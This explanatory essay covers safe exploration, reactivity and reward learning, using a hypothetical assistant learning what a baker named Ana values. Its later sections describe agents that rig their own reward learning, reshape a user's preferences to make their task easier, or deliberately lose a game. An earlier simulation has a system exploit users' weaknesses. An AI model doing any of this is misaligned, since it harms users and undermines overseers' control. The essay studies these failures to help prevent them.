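To be optimal in every environment, an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. If it gives up on something for good after many poor results, there is some computable environment that matches the real one exactly up to that point, but where one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be optimal in that environment. But if one of the things it keeps trying has at least a chance ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving *N* attempts is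 at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as *N* grows.

The theorem covers any event, including the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible, which roughly means the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer even destroy itself incapacitated. The event could also be Ana losing her job for good, provided the assistant's observations would reflect it. An assistant with the guarantee would eventually either cause that loss or become unable to cause it.

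The proof relies on the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the real environment has a value approaching the maximum. An agent that knew it would receive near-perfect rewards forever could safely stop exploring. The assumption seems mild when applied to Ana's life. The infinite time horizon is a more serious limitation, because the theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm will come. The agent in the theorem also observes its rewards, while Ana's assistant has to infer hers, so the result applies to value learners only by analogy.

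The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe such an agent, which chooses between a reliable action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives either 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, or 0 forever. Under the probabilities they choose, the risky action is worth trying at the start, with a value of 0.59 against 0.5 for the reliable one. If it fails at step 100, trying again is worth less than 0.46, so the agent sensibly gives up, though it may miss higher rewards. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. Ana's assistant would likewise have to accept that some facts about her are too dangerous to test.

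### Asking for help before acting

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to defer.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, focus on irreparable harm, which they call catastrophe even when it is small in scale. In each round *t*, an agent faces a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in that round. The probability of avoiding it in every round is the product of these, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$:

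$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. As the number of rounds *T* grows, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks should go to zero.

In general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. If the right action can vary freely between kinds of situation, an answer about one kind doesn't help the agent with the others. The agent will have to guess in many of them, and over enough rounds even small risks make catastrophe almost certain.

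It becomes possible under two main conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when no catastrophe is possible. The mentor's answers must also carry over to similar situations, a condition called local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

If the agent does in situation *x* what the mentor would do in *x′*, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two. The algorithm then works as follows:

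1. It keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, each with a weight.
2. In some randomly chosen rounds it asks the mentor, and lowers the weight of the policies that gave a different answer.
3. In the other rounds it draws a policy from the list, favouring those with more weight, and checks what that policy recommends.
4. If the mentor has taken the recommended action in a similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

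The second step limits how often the agent is wrong, and the fourth limits how much harm each mistake can do.

A great strength of this method is that the agent doesn't need to know what counts as catastrophe, because the guarantee holds for every set of risks that satisfies local generalization. By acting as Ana would, an assistant could therefore avoid taking away something precious to her without learning that it is precious. This deals with the problem that the learner must know her values to recognise harm.

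The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If *n* numbers describe each situation, then over $T$ rounds the bound on regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the bound on questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and other factors. With one number and a million rounds, the bounds are about 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions. With ten numbers, which is very few for describing someone's life, they are about 0.52 and 720,000. These are worst-case bounds, and a real assistant might do much better.

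Local generalization can also fail if the description leaves out something important. Two Thursday shifts may look identical in Ana's calendar even though her best friend works only one of them. The assistant would treat the second shift as familiar, so it would not ask about it.

The agent can be only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application altogether if none exists. To guide the assistant safely on Ana's shifts, a mentor must know what she cares about and what would happen if they were cancelled. Ana knows what she cares about, but she may not know that the manager has a waiting list of people who want her evenings. The manager knows what would happen, so the assistant may need to consult both.

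The wording of the assistant's question also matters. In the model, the mentor says what they would do, not whether a plan is acceptable. Cohen and colleagues warn that some dangerous courses of action may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a mentor would never take them, yet the mentor may not recognise them as dangerous. It is therefore safer for the assistant to ask Ana "What would you do about next week's shifts?" than "May I cancel them?" But if the assistant only does what Ana would have done, it is no longer probing her. It can then learn something new about her values only from her answers, for example when she says what she would do if the bakery closed.

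In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to an agent that must also earn a high reward, with no resets and potentially infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that fell into a trap would do badly by this measure, although it could count as asymptotically optimal. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero. The proof requires the mentor's policy to stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a mentor like Ana if what she wants changes over the years.

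Sometimes an AI system has nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or act, which can gain it at most 1 but lose it any amount. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely. An assistant in that position should leave things as they are.

### Lasting changes to the person

A probe that leaves the world as it was may still change the person permanently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they couldn't have known without it, and also changes their core preferences, their goals or the way they live. Tasting durian for the first time does only the first, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Paul's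 main example of both is becoming a parent. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit describes such personal changes as irrevocable.

Suppose the assistant arranges for Ana to have three months of paid evenings off and then gets her the same shifts back. She can't unlearn what it is like to have her evenings free, and she may want different things than she did before.

This makes the loss of 100 in the earlier calculation hard to estimate, even for Ana, if she has never been without her work. Paul's critics reply that people can often tell what an experience will be like from similar ones, and Ana may once have been off sick for a month. Others argue that someone can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. For example, if everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, it is reasonable to look.

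By the same reasoning, the assistant could tell Ana how other people felt after losing evening work. The philosopher Sarah Moss points out a problem with such evidence. Suppose that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural can't rely on the 50 per cent figure. Similarly, most people might be glad to lose their evening shifts, while most of those with close friends at work would not be.

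Few probes are likely to be transformative on their own. But Carel and Kidd (2019) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences happen gradually and cumulatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. Having coffee with someone is not transformative, and neither is the dinner that follows, but decades together change both people profoundly. A long series of small probes could also transform a person gradually.

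A learner would miss this if it compared Ana only with how she was just before the latest probe. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm similarly treats the current state as home each time it makes a new plan. This suits a rover that has to keep moving, but for a person, the home state should remain the one from before the first probe.

### Lasting knowledge of a person's weaknesses

Restoring Ana's circumstances also doesn't erase what the assistant has learned about her. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system can't learn what people value without also learning how they behave, and often how they go wrong. What people do depends on what they want and on how they make decisions, often irrationally. To infer Ana's values from her reaction to a pay cut, the assistant has to estimate how far fear of losing money distorts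 her choices, and someone who wanted to frighten her could use that estimate too.

They illustrate the danger with a simulated recommender system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of a video relate to the user's preferences, such as its genre, and five to irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. If $\Delta_R$ is how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from their weaknesses, the user watches to the end with probability

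$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}.$$

Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. A good match on weaknesses therefore makes the user more likely to watch without making the video any better for them.

A system that knew everything about its users and tried to get them to finish videos succeeded about 77 per cent of the time, but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. When a system picked the video each user would like best, users watched only about 46 per cent of its videos, but their reward was about +3. For all the systems that began with partial knowledge, users' reward moved towards −2.4 as the systems learned more. The system that started with only the users' preferences did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned their weaknesses.

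Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous than knowing their values. Their simulation supports this only in part, because they built it so that users never benefit when a system knows their weaknesses. Real people can benefit. For example, an assistant that knows Ana panics about rent could set the money aside for her at the start of each month. The harm in the simulation comes from combining this knowledge with the aim of getting videos watched.

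An assistant's aim can change after a probe. Ana may agree to a test by an assistant that works for her, and a year later a loan company may buy the assistant's developer. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) describes what a system with a different aim could do. In its model, a sender tries to influence a receiver whose bias it doesn't know. The sender first explores to narrow down the bias, then mixes exploring with exploiting, and finally only exploits. The paper calls part of this "safe exploration", but the sender is trying to avoid its own losses, not the receiver's. When Ana's assistant varies her pay to find out what a shift is worth to her, it narrows down a fact about her in much the same way, and that fact is still useful after her pay returns to normal.

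The assistant could reduce this danger by keeping its conclusion and deleting the record of how Ana behaved at each level of pay. The conclusion, "Ana probably values her work for itself", is less useful to a lender than knowing how large a pay cut makes her desperate. But it could still be used to harm her, because anyone who wants to put pressure on her can learn from it what she would least like to lose.

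## When testing a preference changes it

What the assistant learns about Ana may be out of date by the time it learns it, because a test can change the preference it measures. Reactivity is a change in a preference or behaviour that results from the act of measuring it. It requires no intent on the learner's part. The assistant could want nothing but an accurate answer, tell Ana everything it is doing and restore her pay afterwards, and still leave her less keen on baking than she was before. (Some learners also gain from such a change, which is a separate problem.)

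The listeners who skipped songs they liked in order to steer an algorithm were also reacting to being measured. But their taste in music presumably stayed the same, so a learner that understood what they were doing could have corrected for it. If a test changes Ana's preference itself, the assistant can be wrong about what she wanted before the test, even if she responds honestly.

### Paying people for something they enjoy

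The best-known example is the overjustification effect. People rewarded for something they already enjoy may do less of it after the reward stops than they did before it began. An obvious way for a value learner to test whether someone values an activity for itself is to pay them for it, stop paying and see whether they carry on. Experiments that demonstrate the effect follow the same steps, so the test may itself make the person do less of the activity.

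Many psychologists in the 1960s expected people to return to their earlier level of activity when a reward ended. Edward Deci suspected they would do less than before, because they would come to see the reward as their reason for acting. He tested this in three experiments with 24, 8 and 24 students, which he published as *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971).

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's experiments. In the first experiment, students assembled three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could go on with the puzzles, read magazines or do anything else they liked, while Deci secretly recorded how long they spent on the puzzles. He took this time as a measure of how much they enjoyed puzzles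 for their own sake. In the second session, he offered half of the students $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, he told those students there was no money left to pay them.

According to figures in Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, the paid students' puzzle time fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the unpaid students' from the first session to the third. That is about a sixth of the break, but with so few students the result was only marginally significant.

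The second experiment was closer to Ana's situation because it took place at work. Two teams of four students wrote headlines for a college newspaper, and for three weeks one team earned $0.50 a headline. After the payments stopped, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, which is doubtful, and with only two teams, almost any other difference between them could explain the result. In the third experiment he gave praise instead of money, and it did not reduce the students' interest. Ryan and colleagues, who work in the tradition Deci founded, concede that a paper with such shaky findings would very likely not get published today.

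Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) provided stronger evidence in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They chose 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a "good player" award for drawing, gave others the same award as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put the pens out again during free play. Children who had been promised the award spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise award. Since both award groups received the same award, the drop came from expecting it while drawing, not from the award itself.

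### How large the effect is

In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 such experiments in a meta-analysis, which they summarise in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001). They measure the effect as *d*, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the typical spread within a group. If *d* is −0.40, about 66 per cent of unrewarded people spend more time on the activity than the average rewarded person. The table shows the effects on what people did when free to choose, after the rewards had ended.

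| Reward | What it might be for Ana | Experiments | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Her manager compliments her bread | 21 | +0.33 |
| Unexpected reward | A surprise bonus after a shift | 9 | +0.01 |
| Reward that doesn't depend on the activity | Pay that arrives whether or not she works | 7 | −0.14 |
| Reward for taking part | Pay for each shift | 55 | −0.40 |
| Reward for finishing | Pay for each completed batch | 19 | −0.44 |
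| Reward for doing well | A bonus for meeting a quality standard | 32 | −0.28 |

The figures for unexpected rewards and for rewards that don't depend on the activity are too close to zero to be evidence of an effect. This is somewhat reassuring about the probe in which Ana is paid whether or not she turns up. But only seven experiments tested rewards that don't depend on the activity, and their margin of error runs from −0.39 to +0.11, so they can't rule out an effect almost as large as that of paying people to take part.

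The damage can last. In studies of children, the effect was at least as strong a week or more after the reward as it was sooner. The damage also depends on how interesting the activity is. In 11 experiments comparing interesting and dull tasks, rewards had a large negative effect on interest in the interesting ones (−0.68) and no reliable effect on the dull ones (+0.18). A bonus for each shift would therefore put Ana's interest at risk only if she already found the work interesting, which is what the assistant is trying to find out.

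In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reviewed about 100 studies and come to a very different conclusion. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996), they maintain that rewards do harm only under a narrow set of conditions, which are easy to avoid. Deci and colleagues object that the 1994 analysis mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, included measurements from before the reward had ended, used unsuitable control groups, and discarded about 20 per cent of the results as outliers, compared with about 4 per cent in their own analysis.

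In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then separated the tasks by how interesting they were. They found that rewards increase motivation on dull tasks but reduce it on interesting ones when the rewards are tangible, announced beforehand and only loosely tied to how well the person performs. When rewards depend on performance, motivation rises or stays the same. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) replied, in a paper also titled *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, that the new analysis appeared to contain the same types of errors as the earlier ones.

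The two groups still disagree about rewards for doing well, but both analyses predict that if Ana finds baking interesting, paying her an announced bonus for each shift, however well she bakes, will reduce her interest. Such a bonus is tangible, expected and loosely tied to performance. Cameron and Pierce may be right that a teacher can easily avoid these conditions, but a value learner that uses money to test whether someone enjoys an activity will tend to create them.

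It is much less clear how far this applies to an adult with a job. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* points out that almost all the experiments used simple tasks, such as puzzles and drawing, and that many of the participants were preschool children. Ana has also been earning wages for years, so pay may already have had whatever effect it has on her interest. More recently, Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, found that offering people thank-you gifts made them less likely to donate, and Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) replicated an online experiment from that work. But this concerns behaviour while the gift is on offer, whereas overjustification concerns behaviour after a reward has gone. Bardach and Murayama note in *The role of rewards in motivation* that studies of rewards in education still give mixed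 results.

### Whether the preference changed or only the behaviour

Tangible rewards reduced the time people chose to spend on an activity by 0.34 on the same scale, but reduced their reported interest by only 0.07. Someone can find puzzles as interesting as before but feel that doing them for nothing is a bad deal after being paid for them. Ana might likewise stop working when a bonus ends because she feels cheated, even though she enjoys baking as much as before.

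A brain-imaging experiment by Murayama and colleagues (2010), which Ryan and colleagues describe, gives some reason to think that the change can include a loss of enjoyment. People played a stopwatch game inside a scanner, and half of them earned money for doing well. In a second session, when nobody could earn anything, the previously paid players showed less activity in brain regions that respond to rewards, and those with the least activity also played least in their free time. Lost enjoyment could explain these results, but so could disappointment about the money.

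The distinction matters for what the assistant does next. An apology and some time might restore Ana's willingness to work if she feels cheated, but they won't if she has lost interest in baking. The assistant can't tell which has happened from the number of shifts she works.

### How choosing affects liking

The assistant could avoid rewards and just offer Ana choices, but choosing between things may also change how much people like them. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm had women students rate household products and then choose one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists usually explained this as rationalisation, in which people ease the discomfort of giving up something attractive by persuading themselves that it wasn't so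 attractive.

Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this experiment would produce the same pattern even if nobody's preferences changed, as long as ratings are imprecise and choices partly reflect what people really like.

Suppose Ana rates two jobs 6 out of 10 each, when her real preferences are 7 for a café and 5 for a hotel kitchen. When she has to choose, she takes the café because she likes it more. If her next ratings are accurate, she gives the café 7 and the hotel 5. Her choice revealed a preference that her first ratings had missed, but because the gap between her ratings has grown by 2 points, it looks as if choosing the café made her like it more.

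Chen and Risen proved that this happens under fairly general conditions, then tested it with people who rated things twice before choosing between them. The options people later chose had already risen relative to the ones they later rejected. A later choice can't have caused this change, so the traditional experiment overstates the effect of choosing. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both. Only the extra change in the first group is evidence that choosing alters preferences.

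Another solution is to stop the choice from revealing existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people pick between pairs of holiday destinations without seeing which was which. Their ratings of the destinations they had picked still rose afterwards, but not when a computer picked for them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled 43 studies with designs that avoid the flaw and found an average effect size of about 0.4. These studies support the idea that choosing something changes how much people like it, which decades of earlier experiments had not properly established.

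This could distort the method that finds what Ana's shifts are worth to her by halving the range seven times, because the method assumes this value stays the same across all seven choices. Suppose a shift starts out worth €2 to her apart from the pay, and this value rises by €2 each time she chooses to work and falls by €2 each time she chooses to stay at home.

1. When her income is the same either way, she works, so the assistant concludes that a shift is worth more than €0. Its value to her rises to €4.
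2. The assistant then offers her €50 to stay at home. She accepts, and the value falls back to €2.
3. She also accepts the next five offers, which go down from €25 to about €1.56. After the last one, a shift is worth −€8 to her.

The assistant concludes that a shift is worth between €0 and €1.56 to Ana, and that she slightly enjoys her work. This estimate is close to her preference at the start, but it is now wrong because she would rather stay at home. The €2 changes in her preference are invented, and easy choices, such as whether to accept €50 to give up something worth €4, probably change people less than hard ones. But the method is designed to move towards hard choices, because the assistant learns the most from them.

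### Being asked about an intention

Even asking Ana a question, which isn't a probe, can change what she does. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) studied this effect in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, using survey and purchase data from American households. People who were asked about their plans to buy a car or a personal computer were more likely to buy one than people who weren't asked. People with little intention of buying became less likely to buy when surveys asked them repeatedly. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product.

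The households were not part of a fully randomised experiment, so other differences between them may explain some of the result. Still, the result suggests that a question can strengthen whatever inclination a person already has. If Ana is slightly inclined to leave the bakery, asking her every week whether she would stay without the pay might push her towards leaving. A single question about work she has done for years would probably have much less effect.

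### Correcting the inference

Reactivity also changes what the assistant should conclude from Ana's response. Suppose the assistant copies Deci's design by paying her a bonus for each shift for a month, then stopping the bonus and letting her ordinary pay arrive whether or not she works. As before, there is an even chance that she values the work for itself. Once the pay is unconditional, she stops working with probability 0.1 if she values the work for itself and 0.8 if she doesn't.

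If the assistant ignores reactivity and she stops, it puts the probability that she values the work at 0.11, as in the original calculation. Now suppose that the bonus has a 20 per cent chance of removing her interest in the work if she has any, after which she behaves like someone who never had it. The probability that she stops, given that she valued the work before the test, is

$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24.$$

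The correct conclusion is therefore

$$P(\text{valued the work before} \mid \text{stops}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.24}{0.5 \times 0.24 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.23.$$

The assistant would put the probability that Ana used to value her work at half what it should be. If she did value it, there is a two in three chance that she stopped after the bonus removed her interest, because that case accounts for 0.16 of the 0.24.

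The probability that she still values the work is lower, about 0.08. An assistant that reports 0.11 is therefore wrong about both her past and her present preference. To get both right, it has to estimate them separately, whichever one it should act on.

Reactivity affects the result less if Ana continues. The probability that she valued the work beforehand is then 0.79, compared with 0.82 for a learner that ignores reactivity. The assistant can be fairly confident in an interest that persists through the test, but should be cautious about concluding that an interest is missing.

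Reactivity also makes the probe less worthwhile. The expected information gain about what Ana originally wanted falls from 0.40 bits to 0.24. If the right job for her is the one that suited her before the test, the probe's value falls from 3.5 to 2.8. This doesn't include the loss of the interest itself. The bonus has a 10 per cent chance overall of removing a real interest. If it does, and each shift was worth €30 to her apart from the pay, she loses €30 on every later shift.

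The 20 per cent is an assumption, and the meta-analyses don't give the true figure, because an average effect of −0.40 could mean that everyone loses a little interest or that a few people lose all of it. If the chance of losing interest were 50 per cent, the probability, after Ana stopped, that she had valued her work would be 0.36. If the chance were 100 per cent, everyone would behave as though they had never valued the work, so the probability would stay at 0.5 and the test would reveal nothing about what she used to want. It would also destroy any interest she had.

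### Telling discovery from change

If Ana stops working after the test, the assistant may have discovered that she never valued the work, or it may have ended an interest she had. Comparing her behaviour before and after the test doesn't show which happened, because she would have gone to work for the pay in either case.

Repeating the comparison with thousands of bakers wouldn't help either. Suppose half of them valued the work and the bonus made a fifth of that half lose interest. Then 52 per cent would stop. The same number would stop if only 40 per cent had valued the work and the bonus had changed nobody, because the test can measure only how many value the work at the end, which is 40 per cent in both cases.

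A control group would help. The assistant's developer could choose bakers at random to receive the bonus, then give everyone unconditional pay and compare the two groups. On the figures above, 55 per cent of those who never had the bonus would keep working, compared with 48 per cent of those who did. This difference of 7 percentage points would show that the bonus had changed some people's preferences. The developer would need about 800 bakers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. On average, 80 of the people who received the bonus would lose an interest they had, so the experiment itself would do a lot of harm. The comparison would also give only a general rate. The assistant could use that rate as a starting point for Ana, but couldn't learn from it whether she was one of the 80.

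The assistant could instead measure Ana's preference twice, as Deci did, by giving her a month of unconditional pay before the bonus and another month after it. If she works through the first month and stops in the second, her preference may well have changed. But people's behaviour also varies for other reasons. If her response in one month doesn't otherwise affect her response in the other, there is a 38 per cent chance that the bonus removed her interest, a 43 per cent chance that she never had any, and a 19 per cent chance that she still has it and stopped for some other reason. Averaging over more months would reduce this uncertainty, but each extra month prolongs the experiment on her and could change her preference again.

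People can also lose interest without any reward. In Deci's experiment with praise, students who received none became less interested from session to session. The assistant might therefore blame the bonus for a loss of interest that would have happened anyway. Repeated measurement works best with a control group, but using both means accepting the drawbacks of each.

Waiting before the final measurement could show whether a reaction is temporary. If Ana is annoyed about losing the bonus, she may get over it in a few weeks and start going in again. But the effect in the children's experiments had not faded after a week, and the longer the assistant waits, the more other things change. By the following spring, Ana's favourite colleague may have left and her rent may have gone up. If she still stays at home, the assistant will find it even harder to tell whether the bonus was the reason.

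## When the learner gains by changing the preference

A bonus can make Ana lose interest in baking even if the assistant is only trying to get an accurate answer. Some assistants would also have an incentive to cause this. Suppose the developer scores the assistant on how well it gives Ana what it has concluded she wants. It can score well by canceling her shifts if it concludes that she wants free evenings, but if it concludes that she wants good work, it has to find a bakery that is hiring, with hours she can manage and colleagues she likes. The assistant therefore scores better if Ana wants her evenings free, and it may be able to make her want that.

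Developers can avoid this by learning the reward function first and fixing it before they train a system to pursue it. The system then can't gain by influencing the learning, and nothing it does later can change the function. An assistant that keeps learning about Ana while it works for her doesn't separate these two stages. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) find in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that such an agent may steer its learning in a convenient direction, refuse to learn, or act as if it is learning something it already knows. It may even choose actions that are worse than an alternative according to every reward function it could end up with.

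### Riggable and influenceable learning

In their model, an agent takes *n* actions and receives an observation after each. Together these form a complete history $h_n = a_1o_1a_2o_2\dots a_no_n$. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation, and the agent starts with a prior ξ, which assigns a probability to each environment. A learning process ρ is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions, written $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. The value of a policy π is then

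$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The policy affects this value in two ways. It changes what happens, and so how much reward a given function *R* gives. It also changes which *R* is applied, because that depends on the history too. An agent that maximises *V* will use both effects to increase it.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the history serves only as evidence about those facts. Formally, there must be some η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

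$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

If no such η exists, the process is influenceable.

Riggability concerns the average conclusion. After a complete history, the agent may still give several reward functions some probability, and their weighted average is

$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$ onwards, the expected value of this average,

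$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n),$$

is the same for every policy π. If the agent can shift it by acting differently, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for a reason that applies to evidence in general. A doctor who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a bone is broken can order an X-ray or a scan. Either result will change her estimate, and her choice of test affects how much she will learn. But before she sees the result, her expected estimate is 30 per cent whichever test she orders.

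### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child who adopts the banker's reward function, $R_B$, receives a reward of 10, and one who adopts the doctor's, $R_D$, receives 1. Whether the child can rig this process depends on what they believe about their parents.

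| Prior | What the child believes | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ₁ | The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Uninfluenceable |
| ξ₂ | Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Banker half the time | Banker half the time | Unriggable but influenceable |
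| ξ₃ | The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

Under ξ₁, the family favours one career, and either parent will reveal which. Under ξ₃, the child already knows how each parent will answer, so they learn nothing by asking, and their choice of parent determines the career.

Under the prior ξ₂, asking one parent rather than the other doesn't make "banker" any more likely, so the child can't rig the process. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that $R_B$ is right after asking the mother, or that $R_D$ is right after asking the father. If facts about the world determined the answer, they would have to make both $R_B$ and $R_D$ certain in the same world, which is impossible, so the choice of parent must itself influence the answer.

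This sort of influence can do harm even though the average conclusion never changes. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white with the goal that white wins, or black with the goal that black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still comes up half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it's much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses deliberately.

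### Two theorems

Theorem 4 shows that for any unriggable process, it's possible to construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history and the same probabilities for what the agent will observe. A policy's value depends only on that average, so the best behaviour is the same under both processes.

The construction works by enlarging the set of environments. Each environment in the new set specifies what would follow every possible sequence of actions, including those the agent never takes. There are usually far more of these environments than histories, which leaves plenty of freedom to attach a reward function to each one so that the averages come out right. For the child with prior ξ₂, one solution is:

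- if both parents would say "banker", the reward function is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$;
- if both would say "doctor", it is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_D - \tfrac{1}{2}R_B$;
- if they would disagree, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.

When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to say either career, so the child's expected reward function is the average of $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. This average is $R_B$, the function the child would have adopted anyway.

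It is implausible that a child whose parents both favour banking should count success in medicine as a loss, so the equivalence holds for behaviour but needn't make sense as an account of what anyone values. The chess process is unriggable and therefore has an uninfluenceable equivalent, but the best policy for both is to swap the goals and lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process protects people only if the right facts determine the reward function.

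A worse problem with riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty, meaning that another policy would have earned more under every reward function the agent could end up with. According to Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy makes this sacrifice. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that keeps mixtures of them consistent.

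One half of the proof is fairly intuitive. If the agent can't shift its average reward function, an option that is better under every function is also better under the average, so the agent takes it. For the other half, suppose two actions lead on average to different reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. These functions can be relabelled to give the following rewards.

| Action | Reward under $R_1$ | Reward under $R_2$ |
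|---|---|---|
| The one that leads to $R_1$ | 1 | −1 |
| The one that leads to $R_2$ | 2 | 0 |

The action in the bottom row is better by 1 under both $R_1$ and $R_2$. But an agent that takes it ends up with $R_2$ and receives 0, while an agent that takes the action in the top row ends up with $R_1$ and receives 1. The agent therefore prefers the action in the top row.

The child with prior ξ₃ would do the same if asking the mother reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the mother would then give a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father would give 1, so the child would ask the mother. The theorem guarantees only that some relabelling of a riggable process's rewards would make it go this badly wrong. A particular process may never do so, though nothing in the learning process itself prevents it.

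### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent has to maximise a reward function written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the function an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the agent has to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time, it can write the function itself. This problem disappears if the agent has to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but its message gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

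To formalise this, the designers pick a default policy π. The reward function in each environment is then whatever the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't influence the answer. (Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action, but it can produce the same kind of odd mixture as $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$.)

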